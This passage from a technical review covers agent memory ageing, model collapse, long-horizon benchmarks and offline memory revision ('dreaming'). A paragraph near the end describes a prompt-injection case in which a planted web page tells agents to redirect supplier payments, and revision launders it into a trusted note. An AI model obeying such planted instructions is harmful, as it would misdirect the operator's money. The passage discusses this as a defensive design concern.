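On easier problems, the number of passes often made little difference. But with a sliding window of only 512 tokens, extra passes raised Ouro's accuracy on two-operation problems from 59.6% to 90.5%. More passes can therefore help a model find and keep relevant facts as well as reason about them.

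All the models trained on the same number of tokens but used different amounts of computation. Four passes through Ouro take about four times the computation of one. Jet-Nemotron repeats only 14 of its 28 blocks, so six passes take about 3.5 times the computation of one. A fairer comparison would give the single-pass model that much extra training, or let it reason in writing before it answers.

The experiments cannot show whether this kind of sleep repairs a degraded system, because the fast weights start at zero for every problem and nothing accumulates from one problem to the next. The longest word problem is also only 3,300 tokens. A system that carried its fast weights through weeks of work might fill them with outdated or mistaken information, and rereading the latest window might not remove it.

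### Model collapse

Replay and dreaming both train models on text that a model wrote. Over many rounds, this can cause model collapse, in which each generation learns from the previous one's output and gets worse. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behaviour narrows significantly.

Rare material disappears because each model trains on only a sample of its predecessor's possible output. Suppose 1 in 1,000 documents mentions a certain disease, and each new model trains only on 1,000 documents generated by the previous one. The chance that a sample leaves the disease out is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model trained on such a sample will not generate documents about the disease, so its successors cannot learn about it either.

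Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe the process as a random walk, in which each generation takes a random step away from the truth. Larger samples make the steps smaller; for a simple average, the squared error of each step is proportional to 1/n, where n is the sample size. With 1,000 examples per generation, the total squared error after 100 generations is proportional to 100/1,000, the same as for an estimate from ten real examples. If the sample doubles each generation, the total never exceeds 2/1,000 on the same scale. Xu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the sample has to keep growing to prevent collapse.

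The usual reply is that developers can keep their real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing real data into each round mitigates collapse in many kinds of statistical model. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which adding generated data to the real data prevented collapse, while replacing old data with generated data increased the error. In the disease example, the original documents would stay in every training set.

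Real data may not remove the harm completely. The same survey cites an analysis of regression models in which even a small constant share of generated data was harmful as the dataset grew. Both results come from simplified models, so neither establishes how much real text a large language model needs. Researchers also disagree about what "model collapse" means, and *Position* (2025) identifies several definitions in the literature. The difference matters to an operator because a small permanent loss of accuracy and a decline into nonsensical output are very different risks.

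Keeping real data is harder when nobody knows which data are real. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) studies this case, which is increasingly relevant to web crawls, and uses a detector to help choose the training text. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Language Generation with Replay* that data cleaning, watermarks and output filters can work in some settings and fail in others.

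The risk for a sleeping system depends on its training data. In the dreaming experiments, the model had access to a real passage when it wrote its texts, and a test determined which texts earned a reward. Consolidation has less protection, because the student learns from the teacher's text and then becomes the next teacher. Behrouz and colleagues cite reports that repeated self-distillation can make training collapse, and argue that consolidating into new weights before dreaming reduces the danger. Their experiments are too short to test this claim over hundreds of sleeps.

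*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. That is a reason to keep earlier versions of the model as well as real text, and to include rare facts in the tests each new version must pass.

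## Benchmarks of agents that run for many steps or sessions

An agent with frozen weights cannot forget through training, but its history grows with every step. A longer task also gives the agent more chances to fail, even if its accuracy at each step stays the same. To separate this effect from degradation as the history grows, researchers ask equally hard questions early and late in the history and compare the accuracy of single answers.

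### Instructions spread over several turns

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested whether models do worse when a user reveals a request bit by bit, using 600 instructions split into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60 (five hours). In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long Jay will take to get ready, then supplies about one fact per turn.

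Splitting the instructions over several messages lowered scores by 39% on average across 15 models and six kinds of task. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7% to 70.7% on maths and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the new wording was not the main cause of the drop. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others.

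Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times and compared each model's 90th-percentile score with its 10th-percentile score. Splitting lowered the 90th-percentile score by 16% but more than doubled the gap between the two scores, to about 50 points.

This decline hardly depends on the length of the conversation, so it is not ageing in the usual sense. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces caused the loss, and splitting it further, into up to eight pieces, made little difference. The models tended to guess the missing details, answer too early, and then rely on that answer even after the user had supplied the facts. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue that the models keep their ability, and that they fail because what they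 assume differs from what users mean. Their method for reducing this mismatch substantially reduced the loss.

Starting a new conversation works better than repeating the facts in the old one. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the user split the instructions across several messages. It scored 76.6% when the user also repeated them all in a final message, and 90.9% when the full list opened a new conversation instead. The 14-point difference between the last two scores suggests that the earlier wrong answers did harm just by remaining in the context. The models in this study date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the losses may be smaller in current models.

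### Accuracy per step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a simple task to separate ageing from exposure. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, and the additions did not get harder as the task went on.

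A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. For example, if the model had 40 instead of 45 and the next word was worth 10, 50 was a correct answer. An early mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost perfect on the first turn when answering without written reasoning, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed 15 turns without a mistake 86% of the time. The models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so they did degrade with longer operation.

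To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which suggests that length alone reduces it. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute it to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

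Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning.

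The error-free history shows the most that an offline clean-up could achieve on this task. For the largest models without reasoning, a clean-up could restore nearly all the lost accuracy. But the researchers knew the right totals, whereas an agent would have to find its own mistakes. When they told models to recheck their work at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

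Deleting old turns was more effective. Gemma3-12B kept going longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer of them. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Deleting turns would not suit a programming agent. Claude Code, for example, became forgetful when a bug deleted its earlier reasoning.

Newer models could also do far more in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at once with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These 2025 results don't show whether accuracy falls over many turns.

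Accuracy per step is harder to measure in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning might explain about 48% of those in ALFWorld (household tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (general assistance). They had no runs with corrected histories for comparison. Accuracy per step is also hard to measure in long business simulations such as Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine. If the agent forgets to reorder stock in the first month, its profits will fall in the second even if its decisions have not become worse.

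### Whether drift levels off

An early decline can level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) tested models on repeated rewriting tasks and on τ-bench, which simulates conversations between a user and an agent with tools. The models' behaviour at first drifted away from what was intended, then settled at a roughly stable distance from it. Reminding the models of their goal reduced that distance.

The paper explains this as a balance between forces that increase drift and forces that reduce it. Suppose each turn adds one unit of drift and removes 20% of the drift so far. The total rises and levels off at five units, where each turn removes as much as it adds. If regular reminders raise the share removed to 50%, the total settles at two. In such a system, drift would soon return to the same level after a reset, whereas regular reminders would lower that level.

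*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) concludes the opposite, that drift accelerates and reduces task success by 42%. Rath projected this figure from a simulation of 847 multi-agent workflows, based on assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models, and also generated the labels for right and wrong answers. The paper's limitations section refers to financial services data and observation windows of up to 18 months, but its methods section describes only simulated workflows and simulated time.

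The 42% is a relative fall in success rate, from 87.3% in workflows that had scored well on Rath's stability index to 50.6% in workflows that had scored badly. The index partly reflects errors and human interventions, so the low-scoring group would probably have had more failures even if no workflow had got worse over time. Most of the index measures how far behaviour has moved from the first 20 interactions, so an agent that found a better method could also count as drifting.

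Rath also simulated a form of consolidation in which, every 50 interactions, an agent summarises the last 100. After 200 interactions, the stability index was 0.81 with consolidation and 0.67 without it. Showing the agents examples of their early behaviour worked better, with an index of 0.86. These results follow from the rules of the simulation and need testing on real agents.

### Memory over 50 sessions

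Most agents that work for weeks cannot keep their whole history in context, so their reliability depends on the notes they keep as memory. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) built AgingBench to measure how this memory changes. They generated conversations between a user and an assistant in six settings, including research, household planning and software development. The main test has 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, and other versions have 200 sessions.

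The user states facts during the first eight sessions, such as a library membership number. Later sessions mention the numbers of an uncle, a cousin and other people. At ten points between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers freeze the memory and ask the same questions about eight of these facts. They mark the answers with fixed rules rather than a language model. Because the questions and correct answers stay the same, a fall in accuracy comes from the longer history and from what the system has done with it.

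Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms of ageing:

- **Compression** removes a fact from memory. They measure the share of facts missing at session 50, including any that the system never wrote down.
- **Interference** hides a fact among similar ones. They measure how far accuracy falls between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that are still in memory.
- **Revision** failures occur when a value has changed. They measure how often the agent answers with a version other than the current one.
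- **Maintenance** failures follow an event such as a change of model. They measure how many more facts go missing than in an identical run without the event.

The table shows the first three losses for ten memory systems. Each cell gives the result with gpt-4o-mini, then with the newer gpt-6-luna. Lower numbers are better. In each result, the same model maintains the memory and answers the questions.

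| Memory system | What it keeps | Facts missing (%) | Fall in accuracy (points) | Superseded answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Every exchange | 0 / 0 | 37 / 37 | 57 / 54 |
| HippoRAG 2 | Every exchange, plus an index of entities | 0 / 0 | 30 / 27 | 70 / 59 |
| A-Mem | A note for each turn | 0 / 0 | 48 / 36 | 72 / 74 |
| MemoryOS | Pages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0 / 0 | 35 / 22 | 87 / 85 |
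| LightMem | Extracted memories | 22 / 1 | 31 / 23 | 65 / 52 |
| SimpleMem | Extracted memories | 8 / 0 | 29 / 11 | 43 / 9 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts that the model can update | 10 / 8 | 29 / 18 | 87 / 35 |
| Self-managed | A notebook that the model edits | 76 / 9 | 17 / 3 | 50 / 6 |
| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after each session | 88 / 56 | 15 / 21 | 56 / 13 |
| Consolidating | The latest session and a summary of the rest | 88 / 97 | 16 / 17 | 19 / 4 |

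Naive RAG stores every exchange and retrieves those most similar to a question, but it increasingly retrieves the wrong ones. The agent then rarely says that it doesn't know the user's library number, and more and more often gives someone else's instead.

Old versions of a changing value cause the same problem. In a test with 200 sessions, Naive RAG with gpt-6-luna found the current value 96% of the time when there had been ten versions, 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. Each search returns about ten exchanges. If a search picked ten versions without regard to date, it would include the current one 50% of the time with 20 versions and 33% with 30, close to the measured rates. An index that ranked newer versions first might therefore solve much of the problem without rewriting any notes.

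The consolidating memory has the opposite weakness. With gpt-4o-mini, 88% of the facts were missing by session 50, but only 19% of answers about changing values were out of date. The second figure is low partly because of the benchmark's design. Changing values had 24 versions over 50 sessions, so the current one was never more than about two sessions old, and this system keeps the latest session word for word. An answer of "unknown" also does not count as out of date, so a system can lower its out-of-date rate by losing the value altogether. The facts that never changed came up only in the first eight sessions and had to be preserved through dozens of rewrites.

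The word limit matters too. Both summarising systems had to compress the history to 2% of its length, or about 1,800 words by session 50. If a summary was still more than 10% over the limit after a second attempt, the software cut off the end. In one run, the line giving the user's favourite cosmetics brand moved from the middle of the summary towards the end as the text grew, and disappeared during a series of such cuts between sessions 30 and 35. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a memory with a tight limit ages with every model they tested. Their main results do not show how much a larger limit would help.

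### What newer models improve

The next table shows accuracy on the unchanging facts at sessions 8 and 50. In the first row, the model has no memory system and reads the entire history before answering.

| Memory | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-6-luna | claude-haiku-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in context | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Naive RAG | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Self-managed notebook | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
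| Consolidating | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

A long history made gpt-4o-mini almost useless but barely affected the two newer models. For simple facts in a history of this length, losing accuracy in a long context is therefore a weakness of particular models that better ones largely avoid.

The newer models also kept good notebooks. In this form of offline consolidation, the model reads the notebook and the new conversation after each session, then adds, changes or deletes individual notes. With claude-haiku-5.5, only 1% of the facts were missing at session 50, but with gpt-4o-mini, one update deleted 86 notes and left five. The notebook, unlike the two summarising systems, has no word limit, so its success does not prove that editing individual notes is better than rewriting a summary of the same length.

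A better model helps much less when it gets only what a search returns. It cannot use a passage that the search misses, which is why Naive RAG declined with all three models.

Even the full history is not enough for some questions. Zhu and colleagues asked gpt-6-luna how many versions of a value there had been, with all 200 sessions in context. It answered correctly 92% of the time when there were six versions and 6% of the time when there were 30. All these histories had the same number of sessions, so the drop in accuracy came from the number of updates rather than the agent's age. In real use, updates accumulate as the agent ages, so the two effects would be hard to separate. A program that adds one to a counter at each update would avoid these counting errors.

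Direct questions also make memory look better than it is. Accuracy fell when a question such as "Who is my current nutritionist?" became a request to draft an email to that person. Most of the failed replies looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing name.

### Finding the faulty stage

A wrong answer can come from a bad note, a bad search or a mistake in using what the search found. AgingBench tells these apart by running the same questions three times. In the first run, the system works normally. In the second, a perfect search returns every relevant item from the system's own memory. In the third, the model receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. The perfect search and the original passages include competing values as well as the right one, without marking which is which. The errors at each stage are then:

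search error = accuracy with perfect search − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with original passages − accuracy with perfect search

use error = 100% − accuracy with original passages

Suppose a system normally gets 60% of answers right, 85% with perfect search and 98% with the original passages. The search then accounts for 25 points of error, the notes for 13 and the model's use of the evidence for 2. (Systems that put their whole memory in the context have no search, so the researchers check whether the answer is in the memory text.)

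In one case, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, while another person, Alex, had an app called CoinWatch that worked with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven systems wrongly named StarlingBank as the bank for the user's app. With perfect search, three of the six answered correctly, including Naive RAG. Naive RAG's own search had found both banks but not the lines showing which app belonged to whom.

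The other three systems gave the right answer only with the original passages. Mem0, for example, had stored a note that "it" worked with StarlingBank, without recording what "it" was, and had no note linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. A better search could not have fixed this. The self-managed notebook recorded both apps with their owners and was the only system to answer correctly without the original passages.

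When given the original passages, gpt-6-luna answered only 2–3% of questions incorrectly at session 50. An operator who keeps the transcripts could therefore in principle use them to repair a damaged memory offline. Reprocessing the notes alone cannot recover a fact they no longer contain. The model also needs the evidence without too much clutter. Mixing the same passages into the context that each system normally supplied left the error rate at 2% for Naive RAG but raised it to 14% for the consolidating memory and 20% for Mem0.

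Zhu and colleagues present these results as a guide to which stage to repair first, not as an exact measure of how much each stage contributes to the failures. One stage can affect another. For example, a vague note is also harder to find.

### Replacing the model that maintains the memory

Operators often switch to a new model and keep the existing memory. To test the effect, Zhu and colleagues ran an agent in which, at session 30, they replaced the model that writes the memory but kept the model that answers questions. They compared the facts in memory at session 50 with those in a run without the change.

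Switching models made almost no difference to systems that store exchanges or extracted facts, because the new model mostly adds to what is already there. It mattered for systems that let the model rewrite old material. When gpt-4o-mini took over a notebook from gpt-6-luna, an extra 18% of the facts in memory at session 8 were gone by session 50. When gpt-6-luna took over from gpt-4o-mini, it saved 21% that would otherwise have been lost.

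Upgrading the model can also cause memory loss. In the consolidating memory, 88% of facts were missing at session 50 with claude-haiku-5.5, compared with 30% with the older claude-haiku-4.5. When the newer model took over the older one's memory, 64% more of the early facts disappeared.

Individual runs varied widely around these averages. For the summary that passed from gpt-6-luna to gpt-4o-mini, the average extra loss was 24%, with a standard deviation of 50 points across 18 simulated histories. If the histories were independent, chance would typically move that average by about 12 points, but Zhu and colleagues note that the histories share some conversations.

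### How far the results apply

AgingBench shows that an agent can degrade over time even when its weights are frozen, but the rates it measures do not predict how fast a real assistant will degrade. The 50-session version contains as much competing material as the researchers would normally spread over 200 sessions, and it changes a preference 24 times, which few users would do in 50 conversations. The conversations are also artificial, with the facts written in by the researchers. In their checks, a strong model given the full history answered 99% of the questions correctly, which suggests that the questions were sound.

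In a rough cost comparison using gpt-6-luna, the main test cost at least $1.30 for Naive RAG, $3.30 for the notebook and $4.80 for the consolidating memory. The consolidating memory cost the most but remembered far fewer of the unchanging facts than either alternative, while the notebook was worth its extra cost over Naive RAG. The notebook and consolidating systems both rewrote their memories from the first session onwards, so the comparison shows how well each kind of consolidation prevents ageing, not whether it can repair a memory that has already declined.

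## Trials of offline revision of an agent's stored memory

An agent that takes notes as it works has to choose what to write before it knows how the work will turn out. It may record a guess as a fact, or a price that changes a week later. Offline revision lets a model revise the notes between sessions, when it can compare them with what happened next. This changes the stored text but not the model's weights.

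Besides merging duplicates, the model checks doubtful notes against transcripts of past sessions and corrects any that the transcripts contradict. It then writes a new store for later sessions. Suppose an office assistant has two notes, "send invoices to Maria" and "send invoices to the accounts team". In a transcript from 2 May, the client announces the switch to the accounts team. The new store needs only one note, with the new recipient and the date of the change.

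Compaction happens during a session, whereas offline revision prepares notes for future sessions. Offline revision can draw on many past sessions at once, and no user has to wait for it.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026), a write-up on a Korean programming forum, describes four layers of memory in Anthropic's version. From bottom to top, they are the transcripts, the agent's notes, a wiki of linked pages organised by topic, and a short text that every new session receives at the start. According to DoNews's *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (2026), a revision can correct notes, build the wiki, choose what goes into the opening text, reorganise the memory around a particular goal, and fill gaps that earlier sessions left.

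### Thinking about a text before the question arrives

In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of offline work, in which a model thinks about a text before anyone asks about it. They split mathematics problems into a context and a question. For example, the context might be that a bakery made 12 trays of 8 rolls and sold 70. While idle, the model could work out that the bakery made 96 rolls and has 26 left. If the question is then how many rolls remain, the model can answer almost immediately.

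Lin and colleagues write the two stages as:

offline: S(c) → c′

when the question arrives: T(q, c′) → a

Here c is the original context, c′ is the version with the model's inferences added, q is the question and a is the answer.

"Sleep-time Compute" tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 7,500 word problems, and four reasoning models on 60 questions from the AIME mathematics competition. When the models did some thinking offline, before the question arrived, they reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after it arrived. More offline thinking raised accuracy by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on AIME, for a similar number of tokens at answer time.

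But o1, one of the reasoning models, gained little from offline thinking. On the word problems, five parallel sets of offline inferences generally worked better than ten. When the models could use the most tokens at answer time, they did slightly better without the offline phase, perhaps because some of the prepared inferences were irrelevant and distracting. Offline thinking helped more when the question was easy to predict from the context.

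The comparisons behind the accuracy gains leave out the offline tokens, so they don't show that offline thinking is a better use of the same computation. A separate analysis counted those tokens at a tenth of the price of tokens produced while a user waits, because fast responses can cost about ten times as much to provide. At that price, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context.

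An invented example shows how much depends on the price. Suppose an answer normally takes 1,000 tokens, but takes only 200 after 20,000 tokens of offline thinking. If an offline token costs 1 unit and a live token costs 10, the average costs per answer are:

without the offline phase: 1,000 × 10 = 10,000

with it, for one question: 20,000 + 200 × 10 = 22,000

with it, for ten questions: 20,000 / 10 + 200 × 10 = 4,000

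For ten questions, the offline phase cuts the average cost per answer by a factor of 2.5, assuming offline tokens are discounted. If all tokens cost 1 unit, the average answer costs 2,200 units with the offline phase and 1,000 without it. Anthropic charges standard token rates for dreaming, so its customers don't get this discount.

These experiments measure efficiency rather than repair, because every problem starts with a correct context and nothing has time to go wrong. *Context Recycling for Long-Horizon LLM Inference* (2026) also measures efficiency rather than repair. Its system answers questions about business data, and a nightly job of about 39 minutes recalculates standard figures and reruns the previous day's top 50 queries. This keeps stored answers current, but the job gets the new answers from the database and doesn't need to correct old notes.

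### Anthropic's dreaming feature

Anthropic announced a feature called dreaming on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers. The feature differs from the "dreaming" stage in Behrouz and colleagues' method, which trains a model's weights.

The Decoder reported that, at launch, users could choose Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6 to run a dream. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), users can let the changes take effect automatically or review them first. The feature also looks across sessions for patterns that no single agent would notice, such as a mistake that several agents keep making.

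According to the same announcement, Harvey, which uses the service for legal drafting, found that its agents' completion rate rose about sixfold in its own tests. The original rate must have been below about 17%, because six times that is already 100%. The rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%, and the agents would be much more useful to a law firm in the second case.

Anthropic doesn't give Harvey's starting rate, the number of tasks, or what memory the agents had before. If they had none, much of the improvement could have come from keeping notes rather than revising them. The lessons included workarounds for particular file types, which an engineer could also have added to the agents' instructions. The claim justifies a proper trial, but it isn't evidence that dreaming reversed a decline.

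### A false note in Pokémon Red

A study Anthropic published on 6 November includes a case much closer to repair, the wrong note that misled Claude in Pokémon Red. Qubit's Hungarian report, *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket*, describes it in detail. Claude had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who steps off a ledge near the entrance lands back on the earlier route and cannot climb straight back up.

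Claude used a building beside the cave entrance as a landmark but wrongly recorded the building as being on the eastern side of the mountain, so each time it left the building, it acted as though it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town, and never reached Cerulean City on the far side.

The researchers then ran a dream on the same folder of notes. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session and found and corrected the mistake. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back into the cave and reached Cerulean City in just under 2,000 steps.

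This is good evidence that revision can repair one kind of failure. The notes had already caused harm, the two runs used the same notes apart from the revision, and the correction removed the cause. But it is a single case, and the false note was easy to check because the log recorded where the player had been. A stronger trial would cover many false notes. It would also include an agent with an empty folder and one that uses the same number of tokens to reread its log during the game, since either might also have escaped the loop.

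The study also compared Fable 5 with the older Sonnet 3.7, but this comparison is weaker evidence about memory. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files totaling nearly a million characters and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had written ten files totaling about 43,000 characters and won four badges. Sonnet 3.7 recorded individual battles, items and characters, and these notes soon went out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps in a row creating and deleting files without making a move in the game.

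Fable 5 mostly recorded strategies and rules it had worked out, which the screen would not show again. This was probably a better use of notes, but Fable 5 is also a much stronger model and might have won more badges even without notes. The technology writer Eric Thomas points out that Anthropic compared only one game per model. A fairer test would give both sets of notes to the same model.

### A wiki built from company documents

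Anthropic also tested whether dreaming could organise a large archive. It used about 350,000 internal documents, some 420 million tokens in total, from Stainless, a software firm it had bought in May. Over 128 consecutive sessions, agents running on Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki based on the documents.

The researchers then asked 25 questions and counted how many grading criteria each set of answers met. The table combines figures from Qubit and from IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*.

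| What the model could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the documents | 53% |
| Search and wiki after 2 sessions | 54% |
| Search and wiki after 128 sessions | 61% |

The rise from 13% to 48%, the most quoted result, mainly shows that a full wiki is more useful than a nearly empty one. Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than ordinary search. The 8-point gain from adding the finished wiki to search is more useful to an operator, but it is uncertain because the test had only 25 questions. If the difference between two methods typically varied by 30 points between questions, chance alone would move the average difference by about 6 points.

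The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question when the model used it with search. If the agents read every document once while building it, that reading used as many tokens as the wiki would save over 21,000 questions. A large company might ask that many, but a small team probably wouldn't, and keeping the wiki up to date would take further sessions.

In another experiment, Claude answered questions about documents from a company merger. It scored 87% with a wiki built offline and 73% with ordinary search, according to РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*. But 박정환 notes that the wiki gave no clear benefit on a task where a single document usually contained the answer. This makes sense if the wiki helps mainly by connecting facts from different documents.

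None of these document tests began with a memory that had got worse, so they are not evidence of repair.

### Memory compared with starting afresh

Anthropic used the database questions in CL-Bench, a test of learning from experience, to compare agents with and without notes. Each question begins a new session. After answering, the agent sees the correct solution and can write notes for later questions.

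Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with notes and 0.655 without them. Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.833 with notes and 0.644 without. The conditions were favourable because the agent learned the right answer after every question and could correct a bad note at once, whereas an office assistant may never find out that it misunderstood a request.

Detailed rules about what to record can make notes less useful. The Romanian news site A1.ro describes a version of the experiment in which researchers told models to record only failures. Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost much of the benefit of memory, while the weaker Sonnet 4.6 lost less. The stronger models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks.

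The likely reason is that the rule excluded the most valuable notes. Without that restriction, Opus 5 recorded rules it had tested, along with past answers and warnings, whereas Sonnet 4.6 mostly recorded untested guesses. Knowing which query worked is usually more helpful than knowing that one failed. Operators should therefore retest strict memory rules written for an older model after an upgrade.

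In other trials, memory was unhelpful or even harmful. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites a study in which the facts changed over time. An agent that added entries to its memory but never replaced them scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. In this study, a revised memory would have to score above 0.31 to be worth having, and well above it to justify the work of revising it.

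A correct memory can also go unused. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) draws partly on Continual-ARC, a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience. It describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but chose six memory entries before it saw each task. When a puzzle recurred and the right rule was available, the agent received that rule in only 40 of 154 cases (26%). Rewriting the rules more clearly would do little for the other 114. The framework would need to choose entries after seeing the task, or give the agent more of them.

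Lorica recommends comparing each agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. Operators could add a third agent that keeps notes but never revises them. Comparing it with the wiped agent would show the effect of keeping notes, and comparing it with an agent that revises its notes offline would show the effect of revision.

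### How revision can damage a memory

Each rewrite can lose details, and the losses compound if each one starts from the previous summary. If a rewrite keeps each fact with probability 0.98, about 36% of the facts (0.98⁵⁰) remain after 50 rewrites and about 13% after 100. In AgingBench, the consolidating memory maintained by gpt-4o-mini did even worse, losing 88% of unchanging facts within 50 sessions.

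Going back to the transcripts prevents these losses from compounding, because each new summary has a complete source. But a single Anthropic dream can read at most 100 sessions, and an agent that runs 20 sessions a day reaches that limit in five days. After that, the operator has to choose which sessions the dream will read, and facts from the others are kept only if the notes already contain them.

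Memory can also collapse in one step. An anonymous wiki, jc-aiwiki, mentions a case in which a single bad rewrite cut an agent's notes from about 18,000 tokens to 122 and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%. A simple check could catch this by rejecting any rewrite that removes more than, say, half of the text, but it would miss the removal of one important sentence.

Checking an agent's notes against a log can correct false records of events, but it may not correct false lessons drawn from those events. Suppose an agent fails to upload a file at noon, succeeds at midnight, and concludes that uploads work only at night. The log confirms both events, so the revision may keep the lesson and even present it as verified. But the noon upload may have failed because the server was down for an hour. If the revision keeps the lesson, the agent would delay every upload until midnight, and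 since those uploads succeed, later logs would seem to support the rule. The agent could discover the mistake only by trying an upload during the day.

Standing instructions are at risk because they may rarely apply. Suppose a user tells an assistant in January never to email clients without permission, and the subject doesn't come up again until June. A revision that keeps frequently used material could drop the instruction before then. Nothing in the recent sessions would show that it was missing until the assistant emailed a client without permission.

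Loading every instruction at the start of each session is only a partial solution. According to DoNews, Anthropic found that too much preloaded text uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions. Any mistake in that text also affects every later task. An operator therefore has to keep it short and check it more carefully than the rest of the memory.

Revision can also make planted text look more trustworthy. An attacker might publish a web page that tells agents to send supplier payments to a new account. The transcript shows that this instruction came from a web page. If a revision turns it into the note "supplier payments go to the new account", the agent can't tell in its next session that a stranger wrote it. Recording each note's source would preserve this information, and the operator could forbid rules that come only from outside documents.

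Private information can spread in the same way. Anthropic promotes dreaming partly as a way to share lessons between agents and identify a team's common preferences. If an employee mentions a medical appointment while rearranging a meeting, a revision that reads the whole team's sessions could put the appointment into notes that colleagues' agents read. Keeping personal and shared stores separate reduces this risk, as long as the revision doesn't read personal transcripts when it writes the shared notes.

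### Logs, versions and review

Keeping the original transcripts is the most important safeguard, because a later revision can use them to correct an earlier one. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a service that always stores messages word for word alongside the notes it extracts. When a new fact replaces an old one on the same topic, the service keeps the old version but returns the latest in searches, so the agent doesn't get two competing answers.

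The software still has to judge correctly which notes are about the same topic. Cloudflare's service lets new instructions replace old ones, as it does with facts. If it treated "you may email Ana" as a newer version of "never email clients without permission", an exception would replace the general rule. The old rule would remain in the history, where a person could find it after something had gone wrong.

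An operator could also keep only the transcripts and search them when necessary, so nothing is lost through rewriting. Search did better than the wiki alone on the Stainless documents. But the agent has to find and combine the relevant passages again for every question, and AgingBench found that this gets harder as similar or outdated entries accumulate.

Restoring an earlier version of the notes requires little computation and works well if the operator knows when the damage happened. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic logs every change to a memory store, so developers can trace where a note came from and restore an older version. But restoring an older version also removes everything useful the agent has learned since then. If a false note dates from March and nobody notices until June, using the log to correct that note is better than losing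 three months of other notes.

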